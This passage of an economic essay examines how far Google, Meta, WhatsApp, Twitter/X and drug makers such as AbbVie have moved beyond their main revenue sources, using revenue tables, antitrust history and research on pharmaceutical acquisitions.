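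By 2007, people had noticed that Google was showing more ads. In *For What It's Worth*, Battelle (2007) said the increase was one of his reasons for rereading the founders' 1998 appendix. Google's advertising revenue has grown greatly since then, but its share of total revenue has shrunk.

| Period | Advertising revenue | Total revenue | Advertising's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $3.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 99% |
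| 2010 | $28.2 billion | $29.3 billion | 96% |
| 2015 | $67.4 billion | $75.0 billion | 90% |
| 2019 | $134.8 billion | $161.9 billion | 83% |
| 2025 | $294.7 billion | $402.8 billion | 73% |
| July–September 2026 | $82.0 billion | $127.6 billion | 64% |

Adjusted for inflation, Google's advertising revenue was more than fifty times as high in 2025 as in the year it went public. The figures up to 2019 come from the company's annual reports, those for 2025 from Beancount's *Alphabet Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026), and those for the latest quarter from 凤凰网.

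Advertising's share of Alphabet's revenue fell slowly for a long time and then quickly. It was 79% in the third quarter of 2022, according to figures in RTTNews' *Alphabet Q3 results miss Street view*, and 72% in the same quarter of 2025, then fell another eight points in a single year. The cause was Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells business software. Cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion and supplied 62% of Alphabet's growth, against 31% for advertising. A year earlier, advertising had supplied 59% of the growth and cloud 27%, according to Alphabet (2025).

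Google's advertising business did not weaken much. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that people clicked on 8% more ads on Google's own sites than a year before, and that advertisers paid 4% more per click. Together these increases account for the 12% rise in search revenue. Only revenue from placing ads on other companies' websites has been shrinking, from $30.4 billion in 2024 to $29.7 billion in 2025.

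Alphabet's profit has been slower than its revenue to shift away from advertising. *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* shows that in 2025 Google Services, the division that includes search, YouTube, subscriptions and phones, made an operating profit of $139.4 billion. The whole company made less, $129.0 billion, because other activities lost money. Alphabet does not publish the profit from advertising alone, but according to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K*, its other lines of business generally have lower margins.

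Cloud is the one new business that has begun to change this. It lost $5.6 billion in 2020, made its first annual profit of $1.7 billion in 2023, and made $13.9 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, it made $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That was 27% of Alphabet's operating profit, up from about 12% a year before. Advertising paid for cloud's losses for years, much as Netflix's DVDs paid for streaming. Unlike Netflix, though, Google was adding to a business that was still growing, not replacing one it expected to die.

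In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, cloud revenue has made Google less dependent on advertisers but more exposed to particular customers. Google has millions of advertisers, and few of them could hurt it by leaving. Cloud's growth comes largely from companies buying computing power for AI, some on a very large scale. Rijo reported that Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog of contracted revenue includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

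Subscriptions, app sales and devices brought in $48.1 billion in 2025, 19% more than the year before and about 12% of Alphabet's revenue. They include YouTube's paid services, the Google Play store and Pixel phones.

Other Bets, Alphabet's collection of more speculative companies, brings in 0.3% of Alphabet's revenue after more than a decade. These ventures looked the least like advertising, and the best known is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Other Bets had revenue of about $1.5 billion in both 2023 and 2025, and it lost $16 billion from 2023 through 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

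### Pressure on the search team

The clearest evidence on the 1998 prediction came from a lawsuit. In 2020 the US Justice Department and a group of states accused Google of illegally protecting its monopoly in search. Their main complaint was that Google paid other companies to make it the default search engine on their devices and browsers. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to Apple, phone makers and others, including Mozilla, whose Firefox browser depends on the payments. The trial made public internal emails from 2019.

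In February 2019, search revenue was behind plan, and managers declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem that takes staff away from their normal work. Engineers from Search had to help the advertising side find out why the number of searches was growing too slowly. Ben Gomes, who ran Search, complained that his team was getting "too close to the money".

Gomes also explained in an email why the number of searches was a dangerous target. Google could easily raise it by making search worse, for example by turning off spelling correction or holding back ranking improvements. Someone who doesn't find the answer on the first search may search three times and see three sets of ads. This is the same problem as the missing airline homepage, this time described by the person in charge of Google's search engine.

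That spring Jerry Dischler, a senior advertising executive, asked whether the team behind Google's Chrome browser could undo a change that had reduced searches. He mentioned the sales team's targets and the likely effect on the share price. He said he did not want the message to be that Google was doing this because the advertising team needed revenue. In June 2020 Prabhakar Raghavan, who already ran the advertising business, took over Search as well, and Gomes moved to another job.

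In a widely read 2024 essay, the writer Ed Zitron argued that the advertising side had won and that this had made Google's search results worse. He suggested that a March 2019 update to the ranking system had undone earlier improvements. Google called this "baseless speculation" and said that the update was designed to improve results and that its advertising systems do not affect unpaid results.

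The emails do not settle this dispute. They show executives weighing revenue against search quality, and the head of Search at the time objecting. They do not show Google changing its rankings to sell more ads, or any advertiser buying a better place in the unpaid results, which the 2004 letter ruled out. The letter's comparison with a newspaper has held up less well. A newspaper that separates its articles from its ads would not let its head of advertising run the newsroom, but Google put its head of advertising in charge of Search.

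Brin and Page also feared a subtler bias, in which a search engine adds a factor for friendly companies and subtracts one for competitors. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for something very close to this. Google had displayed its own shopping comparison service prominently while its ranking system demoted rival services. Google argued that it had designed these results to help shoppers, but the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

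In the American case, Judge Amit Mehta cited a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. The study does not show that Google did so, and Mehta also found that Google had the best search engine and had kept investing in it. But the study suggests that the risk of losing users put little pressure on Google, so the quality of search depended more on what its managers wanted.

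Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. In September 2025 he rejected the government's request to make Google sell Chrome, Quartz reported. Instead he banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. Google must also disclose significant changes to its ad auctions, after Dischler testified that it sometimes raised prices without telling advertisers. In December 2025 Mehta limited contracts for default placement to one year. Google can still pay for those placements, and the remedies leave search and advertising under the same management. In early 2026 Google appealed to overturn the ruling, and the government appealed for tougher remedies.

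### Did advertising serve the mission?

Google's stated mission is to organise the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful. Its defenders can say that advertising made this possible by keeping search free and paying for research that few other companies could afford.

The first half of this argument is fairly strong. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, estimated that the median American user would want about $17,500 to give up all search engines for a year. Google's 2025 advertising revenue, spread over three billion users, comes to less than $100 each. The comparison overstates Google's value, because someone who lost Google could use another search engine. Still, the gap is so large that ad-funded search has probably been a very good deal for most of its users.

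It is harder to say whether another way of funding search would have been better. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business, left and helped found Neeva, an ad-free subscription search engine. It closed its consumer service in 2023, about two years after launch. This suggests that few people will pay for search, though Neeva was competing with a free product that was already the default on most phones. Brin and Page wanted a publicly funded academic search engine in 1998, but nobody has tested one at anything like Google's scale.

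The research half of the argument rests on the more than $200 billion that Alphabet has spent on research and development in five years, according to its annual report. Most of this goes into products that Google sells or puts ads on, and Google would have to spend much of it to keep up with rivals. The two parts of the accounts furthest from current products are Other Bets and "Alphabet-level activities", the latter of which includes central AI research and other company-wide costs. Together they lost $24.3 billion in 2025, equal to 17% of the operating profit from Google Services. In the same year Alphabet paid $10 billion in dividends, and its board authorised another $70 billion of share buybacks.

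Some of the research clearly served people outside the company. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and competitors were free to use it. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, has given away predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. But Google has shared less as AI has become more important to its income. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position.

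Advertising may also have slowed Google's use of its own inventions. Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021, but only opened a chatbot to the public in 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Google had good reasons for caution, since the models made things up, but the replacement effect would predict the same delay because a direct answer gives people less reason to click on an ad. Once a rival had launched, Google moved quickly, as an incumbent should when its old profit is no longer safe. It put AI answers into search, and Pichai said in October 2026 that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years.

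The race that followed has used up the surplus. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was minus $9.1 billion, despite $82 billion of advertising revenue. Rijo reported that Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Cloud contracts should pay back part of the spending, and one quarter may not be typical. Waymo has been relying more on outside money. Hong reported that it raised $16 billion in February 2026, in a round that included outside investors, and borrowed $5 billion in October.

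## Did social media companies find another way to earn money?

Google now gets a smaller share of its revenue from advertising than it used to, but Facebook gets a larger one. Advertising brought in 85% of Facebook's revenue in 2011, the last full year before it went public, and almost 98% in the third quarter of 2026.

Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter made different promises about advertising. Facebook promised to spend what it earned on better services, whatever the source of the money. WhatsApp, a messaging app, refused advertising and charged its users a small fee. While buying Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk told investors that advertising would fall below half of its revenue by 2028.

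### Facebook and the games business

In *Facebook IPO*, a letter to investors reprinted by ABC News, Facebook's founder Zuckerberg (2012) promised, "We don't build services to make money; we make money to build better services." Fortune's *the problem with the founders letter* (2012), published that week, called this disingenuous because Facebook's biggest success was helping advertisers target people with the data it held on them. But Facebook's dependence on advertising did not break Zuckerberg's promise, because he had not promised to avoid it.

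At that point Facebook seemed to be diversifying. Advertising had made up 98% of its revenue in 2009 and 95% in 2010, according to infoDOCKET's *a selection of fast facts and stats* (2012), which quotes the company's filing. The rest came almost entirely from games. When a player bought a virtual tractor or some poker chips, the payment went through Facebook, which kept up to 30%. Zynga, the developer of *FarmVille*, accounted for about 12% of Facebook's revenue in 2011, including the ads Zynga bought, according to MarTech's *Facebook Files To Go Public, The S-1 Is Live*. Facebook said in its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012) that it might extend the payments system to other kinds of app.

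| Period | Advertising revenue | Total revenue | Advertising's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $3.2 billion | $3.7 billion | 85% |
| 2016 | $26.9 billion | $27.6 billion | 97% |
| 2021 | $114.9 billion | $117.9 billion | 97% |
| 2025 | $196.2 billion | $201.0 billion | 98% |
| July–September 2026 | $63.1 billion | $64.6 billion | 98% |

The company has called itself Meta since 2021. The figures for 2025 come from Meta (2026), and those for the latest quarter come from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

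Smartphones ended Facebook's diversification into payments. Facebook had collected a fee on payments in games that people played on computers. When players moved to phones, Apple and Google collected the fee instead because they ran the app stores. Facebook's income from payments peaked at just under $1 billion in 2014 and then declined. The move to phones could have hurt advertising too. In its 2012 filing, Facebook warned that people were switching to its mobile apps, "where we do not currently display ads". It started showing ads there within months, and by the end of 2013 mobile ads brought in more than half of its advertising revenue.

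Facebook's advertising revenue has fallen in only one year since then, by about 1% in 2022. It is still growing quickly. According to Meta (2026), the company showed 14% more ads in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each.

### Libra

Facebook tried payments again in June 2019, when it announced Libra, a digital currency that people could send to each other through its apps. A Geneva-based group of companies and charities would manage the currency and back it with reserves of ordinary money. Central banks and finance ministers objected that a company with more than two billion users might run a private money system. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard left the project that October. Facebook shrank the plan and renamed it Diem, but American regulators never approved it, and the group sold the technology in January 2022 for about $200 million.

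Libra might not have reduced Facebook's dependence on advertising even if it had worked. David Marcus, who ran the project, said that easier payments would lead small businesses to sell more on Facebook's apps and therefore to buy more ads there.

### The metaverse

In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta and said it would put the "metaverse" first, meaning virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets and, eventually, glasses. Zuckerberg predicted that within a decade the metaverse would reach a billion people and host hundreds of billions of dollars of commerce. He also repeated his 2012 line that the company makes money to build better services.

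Meta had a commercial reason to want its own devices. Earlier that year, Apple had begun requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Meta estimated that this would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. In terms of resource dependence theory, Meta depended on Apple as well as on advertisers, and the metaverse was partly an attempt to end its dependence on Apple.

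Reality Labs, the division that makes the headsets and glasses, has not become a significant source of revenue.

| Period | Reality Labs revenue | Reality Labs operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.3 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 2022 | $2.2 billion | $13.7 billion |
| 2023 | $1.9 billion | $16.1 billion |
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $17.7 billion |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion | $19.2 billion |
| January–September 2026 | $1.3 billion | $12.8 billion |

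Meta's Reality Labs lost about $88 billion between late 2020 and June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026), and its total losses reached about $92 billion the next quarter. Its revenue was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2021, according to Stock Analysis on Net's *Reportable Segments*. In 2025 it spent nearly $10 for every dollar it took in. Google's cloud business also lost billions of dollars a year at first, but its revenue grew quickly during that time.

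In early 2026 Meta cut hundreds of jobs from Reality Labs and reduced work on Horizon Worlds, its main virtual world, to basic maintenance. Zuckerberg now says the company will release new virtual reality devices only when it has "major breakthroughs", according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Smart glasses have done better than headsets. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18–19 billion this year and about $15 billion in 2027.

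The metaverse is the clearest case among these companies of a first business paying for something new on a very large scale. Meta's apps made an operating profit of $102.5 billion in 2025, and Reality Labs used up 19% of it. Few companies could have kept this up for five years, but Meta could because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes. Meta kept its promise to spend advertising money on building new services, but customers bought few of them, so it remained as dependent on advertising as before.

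### Paying to avoid ads in Europe

Until 2023 nobody could pay Facebook to stop showing them ads. Then European courts and regulators rejected Meta's legal grounds for using people's personal data to target ads without their consent. That November Meta offered users in the European Union a choice between agreeing to the targeting and paying for Facebook and Instagram without ads, at €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone.

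In 2023, Meta charged about €120 a year for its web subscription, more than the roughly $76 it earned from advertising to each monthly Facebook user in Europe. A year later it cut the web price to €5.99 a month, or about €72 a year, which is close to what it had earned from an average user.

Few people seem to have bought the subscription. Meta does not publish the number of subscribers, but its accounts can be used to estimate an upper limit. Its apps earned $2.6 billion worldwide in 2025 from sources other than advertising. If 5% of Facebook's roughly 260 million EU users had subscribed for the full year, they would have brought in about $1.1 billion, over 40% of that total. But most of the $2.6 billion came from businesses that pay to send WhatsApp messages and from Meta Verified, a paid badge for accounts, according to PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending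 surge* (2025). The share of EU users who subscribe is therefore probably well below 5%.

The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for offering only these two choices. It wanted a free version that used less personal data. Meta (2025) warned investors that the Commission's demands could significantly damage its European revenue, and in January 2026 it said it had agreed to further changes. The result was a different kind of advertising, while subscriptions remained a minor option.

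### Muse

Meta's latest attempt is Muse, an AI agent that can run errands such as shopping on a user's behalf. It launched in September 2026 and is free, with paid plans for heavy users. Meta also intends to charge businesses for some services and take a commission on purchases. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told the newspaper *Nikkei* that Muse has no ads and Meta has no plans for them, as 李 reported in *高管揭示Meta AI订阅变现新路*.

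Zuckerberg expects Muse eventually to earn more per user than Meta's social apps do (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). That is a demanding target in the United States, where the apps earn several hundred dollars a year from each user. The average purchase through Muse is about $200, according to InternetUA's *Meta хоче заробляти на ШІ більше, ніж на Facebook та Instagram* (2026). Meta has not announced its commission. If it took 3%, it would earn $6 on a typical purchase and need 50 purchases a year from each user to make $300 per user. Ten million such users would bring in $3 billion, or 1.5% of Meta's 2025 advertising revenue. Muse also needs a lot of computing power and is not yet profitable, according to IT之家's *Meta CEO扎克伯格：长期烧钱的Muse和Reality Labs终于盈利在望* (2026).

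Saying there are "no plans" for ads is a weak commitment, as the history of Facebook's mobile apps suggests. Neely (2026), in *Meta free-agent economics*, predicted that Meta would make money from Muse through sponsored recommendations and preferred merchants as well as commissions. Neely, a consultant, was guessing about a product less than three weeks old. But Meta already has advertisers and the systems for selling to them, so it could add ads to Muse much more cheaply than a newcomer could add them to its own product.

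AI has so far helped Meta mainly by making its ads more effective and keeping people on its apps for longer. It has also used up Meta's surplus cash. In the third quarter of 2026 the company spent $34.9 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets, and its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion. According to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), Meta is moving investment out of Reality Labs, its earlier bet, and creating a new class of shares to keep paying for AI. Advertising funds both Reality Labs and AI.

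### WhatsApp gives up its fee

WhatsApp is the only one of the three that began with a revenue source other than advertising. Jan Koum and Brian Acton, who founded it in 2009, had both worked at Yahoo and disliked its dependence on ads. In a June 2012 post called *Why we don't sell ads*, Koum wrote that "when advertising is involved you the user are the product". WhatsApp instead charged its users, in most places 99 cents a year after a free first year.

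WhatsApp was very cheap to run. It had about 55 employees and some 450 million monthly users when Facebook agreed to buy it in February 2014. But it barely collected its annual fee of about $1. Its revenue in 2013 was $10.2 million, about three cents for each person using it at the end of the year. It lost $138 million that year, mostly because it paid staff in shares, so the business was cheaper to run than the loss suggests. If all 450 million users had paid, the fee would have brought in about $445 million a year, easily enough to run such a small company.

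Facebook eventually paid about $22 billion for WhatsApp, mostly in its own shares. Jan Koum, WhatsApp's co-founder, told users that nothing would change, that the fee would stay, and that there would be "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication".

In January 2016 WhatsApp dropped the fee. It explained that many users had no debit or credit card and worried about losing touch with friends and family after their free year. It said it was not replacing the fee with ads, but would look for ways to let businesses such as banks and airlines contact their customers.

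That explanation is plausible, but an annual fee of 99 cents also made little sense for Facebook, the new owner. WhatsApp had almost a billion users, so the fee could have raised at most about $1 billion a year, and recovering the purchase price would have taken more than twenty years even if every user paid. By comparison, Facebook earned about $15 per monthly user from advertising in 2016. Facebook may have bought WhatsApp partly to prevent it from becoming a rival, as American antitrust officials later alleged in a case that a judge rejected in 2025. If so, Facebook did not need to recover the whole price from WhatsApp's users, but it still had little reason to settle for 99 cents from each of them.

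In 2016 WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook, which could use them to target ads on its own apps. Facebook had told European regulators reviewing its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 that it could not reliably match accounts on the two services. The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for giving misleading information.

Acton left that year, giving up shares worth about $850 million. He told *Forbes* in 2018 that he had proposed charging users a tiny amount for messages beyond a free allowance. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, told him it would not scale. Acton said he took this to mean it would make less money than ads. Koum announced his departure in April 2018, after disputes with Facebook over data and encryption, according to *The Washington Post*.

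Marcus, who had worked with both founders at Facebook, published a reply to Acton. He wrote that Zuckerberg had protected WhatsApp's independence for years, at considerable expense, and had backed its move to full encryption. He also accused Acton of delaying work on charging businesses for messages, the alternative to advertising that Facebook had agreed to. The two accounts are compatible, since Facebook waited a long time for money from WhatsApp but also declined to keep a model that would have covered the app's costs and earned little more.

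WhatsApp started charging businesses for messages in 2018. By the end of 2025 this brought in about $2 billion a year, according to Meta's finance chief. Before the app carried any ads, it also earned advertising money from Facebook and Instagram ads that open a WhatsApp chat when tapped. By late 2022 these were bringing in $1.5 billion a year.

Meta announced in June 2025 that it would put ads in WhatsApp. The ads appear in the Updates tab, next to the short-lived photos and videos people post there, and away from private chats. Meta said it would not use the content of messages to target the ads, and that people who use the app only to talk to friends and family would see no difference.

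Meta can argue that it has kept Koum's 2014 assurance, which ruled out ads that interrupt people's communication, because the ads appear in another tab. But WhatsApp has clearly abandoned the position in its 2012 post, which rejected advertising altogether. Meta had little trouble abandoning it because the founders who held it had sold the company and left. Their contract let them receive all their shares early if Facebook imposed ways of making money that they opposed, but this did nothing for users.

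### Twitter's plan for 2028

In April 2022, before he owned Twitter, Musk wrote on the platform that its reliance on advertising money greatly increased the power of corporations to dictate policy. This is consistent with Pfeffer and Salancik's theory of resource dependence. The following month *The New York Times* reported that his presentation to investors included a plan to increase Twitter's revenue fivefold.

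| | 2021 | Musk's plan for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $4.5 billion | $12 billion |
| Subscription revenue | very little | $10 billion |
| Total revenue | $5.1 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Advertising's share | 89% | 45% |

Musk expected Twitter's advertising revenue to more than double and its subscription revenue to grow much faster. His plan would have made Twitter less dependent on advertisers without requiring investors to sacrifice anything. He also assumed that 69 million people would subscribe to Twitter Blue, the company's paid service, by 2025.

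Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022 and relaunched Twitter Blue two weeks later at $8 a month. Subscribers received the blue tick, which had previously shown that Twitter had verified an account's identity. Impostors bought ticks immediately. One account posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free, and the real company stopped advertising on Twitter, so the new subscription had damaged Twitter's advertising business within days.

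Many other advertisers left because they feared their ads would appear next to offensive content, since Musk had cut the staff who moderated posts. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had dropped by about half. More advertisers, including Disney and IBM, paused their spending that November after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. Speaking in New York, he accused advertisers of trying to blackmail him with money and used an obscenity to tell them to go away.

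The owner of X, as Twitter was by then called, thus refused to accommodate the advertisers who supplied most of its revenue, which resource dependence theory suggests is rare. The company suffered badly for it, but still sought their business. Musk had hired Linda Yaccarino, NBCUniversal's head of advertising, as chief executive in 2023, largely to win advertisers back, and in 2024 X sued a group of them for organising what it called an illegal boycott.

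Subscriptions grew slowly at first. The software developer Travis Brown estimated that about 640,000 people were paying in the spring of 2023, less than 1% of the plan's target for 2025. X added more expensive tiers and put subscribers' replies above other people's. In early 2026 a senior manager said subscriptions were bringing in $1 billion a year. If each subscriber paid $96 a year, that would mean about ten million subscribers, roughly 2% of the monthly users X claims.

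X no longer publishes its own accounts. Musk's AI company, xAI, bought it in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. Bloomberg reported that X had revenue of $752 million in the third quarter of 2025, or about $3 billion a year. The research firm eMarketer estimated its advertising revenue for that year at about $2.3 billion. By these estimates, advertising still supplied between two thirds and four fifths of X's revenue when SpaceX took over.

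X reduced advertising's share of its revenue by more than Facebook has in fifteen years, but this seems to be mainly because its advertising revenue fell by about half. Subscriptions replaced less than half of the lost revenue. They brought in roughly what X needed each year to pay the interest on the approximately $13 billion Musk borrowed to buy it.

### Why users rarely pay

These companies struggled to charge users even though people value their services highly. In a laboratory experiment that Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers ran in the Netherlands, the median participant wanted more than €500 to give up WhatsApp for a month, yet the company was collecting a few cents a year from each user.

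Part of the explanation is that people put a lower value on a service when asked to pay for it than when asked to give it up. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, asked Americans how much they would pay to use Facebook and how much they would demand to stop using it. The median answers were about $5 a month to keep it and about $60 a month to give it up. Some respondents may have been protesting against paying for something they already had for free. Whatever the reason for this reluctance, a company can avoid it by showing ads instead of charging a fee.

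A network also loses value when some of its users leave. Suppose 1,000 people use a messaging app, and each would pay one cent a year for every other person they can reach, which makes the app worth about $10 a year to each of them. If the company charges $6 a year, and half the users drop out because they have no bank card, the app is worth about $5 to those who remain. That is less than the fee, so they have a reason to leave too. A free app would keep all 1,000 users, and advertisers pay more to reach a larger audience.

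Optional subscriptions can reduce a network's revenue, because the people most willing to pay are often the ones advertisers most want to reach. Suppose a network earns $50 a year in advertising from each of 95 ordinary users and $200 from each of five heavy users with high incomes. If those five buy an ad-free version for $100 a year, the network gains $500 in fees and loses $1,000 in advertising. It could charge more than $200, but then fewer people would pay.

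In 2025 Meta earned about $56 from each person who used its apps daily, but its revenue per user varies widely by region. In 2023, the last year for which it published a breakdown, it earned about $227 per monthly Facebook user in the United States and Canada and about $20 in Asia. A single worldwide fee would be too low to replace American advertising revenue or too high for most Asian users. Twitter faced a similar problem on a smaller scale. Replacing its 2021 advertising revenue would have required 47 million people, more than a fifth of its daily users, to pay $96 a year.

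Social media companies don't have to depend on advertising. Tencent, which owns the Chinese messaging app WeChat, got only about 18% of its revenue from advertising in 2024. Games and other digital services brought in nearly half, and payments and business services about a third. Facebook tried to build both businesses, games with Zynga and payments with Libra. Tencent built its payments service early, in a country where few people had credit cards, and without the opposition from regulators that stopped Libra. It also makes many of its own games, whereas Facebook earned a fee on other companies' games and lost it when they moved to phones.

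### What the companies say in their defence

Zuckerberg has defended advertising mainly by arguing that a service for everyone has to be free. He told the US Senate in 2018 that there would always be a free version of Facebook, and he made the case at greater length in *The Wall Street Journal* the following year. The argument is persuasive for most of the world, because ads shown to rich users help pay for a service that billions of poorer people use, and a fee would exclude many of them, as WhatsApp found. It is less persuasive as an argument against offering a paid version alongside the free one. Meta offered no such version anywhere until European regulators forced it to change.

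The 2012 letter instead justified making money as a way to build better services. Meta spent $57.4 billion on research and development in 2025, much of it on the advertising business and on keeping up with rivals in AI. It also spent $31.6 billion on share buybacks and dividends.

Meta has sometimes tried to improve its service even when doing so would cost it money. In late 2017, Facebook made changes such as showing people fewer viral videos, which Zuckerberg said had cut the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day. In January 2018, the company went further and announced that the feed would favour posts from friends and family, although *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that Facebook's own researchers thought this second change had rewarded angry posts.

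In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay state governments about $18 billion over ten years, depending partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate, to settle claims that its apps had harmed teenagers' mental health. In November 2025 Reuters reported that, in internal documents, Meta had estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to one document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue. Meta replied that the 10% estimate was rough and far too broad, that the 0.15% was a forecast, not a limit, and that it had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025.

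## Do drug companies' profits pay for the research they are said to fund?

Meta can keep selling ads for as long as people use its apps, but a drug company usually knows years in advance when its best product will stop earning much, because rivals may copy it once its patents expire. Drug makers therefore have to replace their main source of revenue repeatedly, which Google and Meta have mostly avoided.

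Drug makers also defend their prices with an argument much like the one AI developers use, that selling today's products pays for something more valuable later. This could mean that companies fund research out of their profits, or that the prospect of profits persuades companies and investors to fund research, whether or not the company has earned anything yet. The second claim can be true without the first, because small companies with nothing to sell raise money on prospects alone. Most of the evidence supports the second claim better than the first.

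### Humira before and after

A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. Companies file early and then spend years on trials, so a new drug often has the market to itself for only 12 to 14 years. Generic copies of a pill can then take most of its sales within a year or two. Biologics, which are made in living cells, tend to lose revenue more slowly because they are harder to copy.

Humira is a biologic for rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis and other diseases in which the immune system attacks the body. Its maker, AbbVie, got 57% of its revenue from the drug when it became an independent company in 2013. The main American patent expired in 2016, but AbbVie had obtained more than 100 others, covering things such as doses and manufacturing methods. It then reached settlements with rivals that kept their versions off the American market until January 2023.

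| | Humira revenue | Skyrizi and Rinvoq revenue | AbbVie's total revenue | Humira's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $21.2 billion | $7.7 billion | $58.1 billion | 37% |
| 2023 | $14.4 billion | $11.7 billion | $54.3 billion | 27% |
| 2024 | $9.0 billion | $17.7 billion | $56.3 billion | 16% |
| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $25.9 billion | $61.2 billion | 7% |

AbbVie's revenue from Humira fell by 79% in the three years to 2025. Rivals won few of its patients at first, but AbbVie had to give insurers much larger discounts to keep them. Over the same period, Skyrizi and Rinvoq, its newer drugs for immune diseases, added slightly more revenue than Humira lost. The figures for 2025 come from AbbVie (2026) and the earlier ones from its annual reports.

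AbbVie protected Humira's revenue in the United States for about six years after the main patent expired, so it did not give that revenue up by choice. But it did replace the revenue, which few companies manage on this scale. The replacement drugs treat many of the same diseases, and the same specialists prescribe them. AbbVie licensed one of them, Skyrizi, from Boehringer Ingelheim in 2016. In 2020 it also bought Allergan, the maker of Botox, for $63 billion, partly to have other income when Humira declined.

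### Buying a replacement

*Find and Replace* (Krieger, Li and Thakor, 2022) studied how drug companies react to an unexpected loss of revenue from a product. Patent expiry is a poor test of this because companies see it coming and may adjust their research years beforehand. The paper instead used the public warnings that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, issues about newly discovered dangers in drugs already on sale. Such a warning reduces the company's revenue even if the drug stays on the market. The paper compared companies that received a warning with drug companies that did not, over a three-year window around each warning.

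Companies that received a warning raised their research spending, as a share of total assets, by 21% relative to companies that received none. After controls for company characteristics and time trends, their chance of buying a drug from outside rose by 8 percentage points, a large increase from the usual 11%. The drugs they bought treated the same kinds of disease as the damaged product. Krieger and colleagues found no significant change in how many new projects the companies started in-house.

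These companies raised their research spending just after losing revenue. If cash on hand determined that spending, they should have cut it. Most were large enough to have savings or to borrow, so a smaller company might well have behaved differently.

Krieger and colleagues attribute the purchases to what a company has already spent on selling. Suppose an approved drug for some disease would earn 100, and a safety scare reduces this to 80. The company whose drug was hit by the scare already has sales staff who know the right doctors, while a newcomer would have to spend 40 to build a similar staff. A small firm then offers both companies a drug with a 60% chance of approval. The drug is worth 48 to the established company (60% of 80) but only 24 to the newcomer (60% of 40), so the established company outbids the newcomer.

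The scare also drives the newcomer out of research. Suppose it had an early project with a 20% chance of success that would cost another 10 to finish. Before the scare, it expected to gain 2 (20% of 60, minus 10). Afterwards, it expects to lose 2 (20% of 40, minus 10), so it stops. In the data, Krieger and colleagues also found that companies that had been developing drugs for the same area started fewer projects there and closed more.

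*Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Akari, Chatterjee and Higgins, 2024) also found that companies raise research spending after a shock to an existing product, and that they invest in making that product safer. Unlike the earlier study, it found that competitors seemed to learn from the episode and made similar investments.

Some acquisitions reduce research. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, found that companies were less likely to develop a drug project they had bought if it overlapped with their own products. They conservatively estimated that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer wanted to end the project to prevent competition. Overlap reduced development more when the buyer faced little competition or its own patents had a long time to run. This is the replacement effect again, since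 a company gains little from a new drug that takes sales from one it still has under patent. As its patents near expiry, it has less revenue to protect and more reason to develop the new drug.

### Does a bigger market bring more drugs?

The effect of revenue on research is hard to measure because research also creates revenue. A good new heart drug makes the market for heart drugs bigger, so research and revenue would rise together even if companies ignored market size. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) avoids this problem by using changes in the American population, which drug research is unlikely to have caused.

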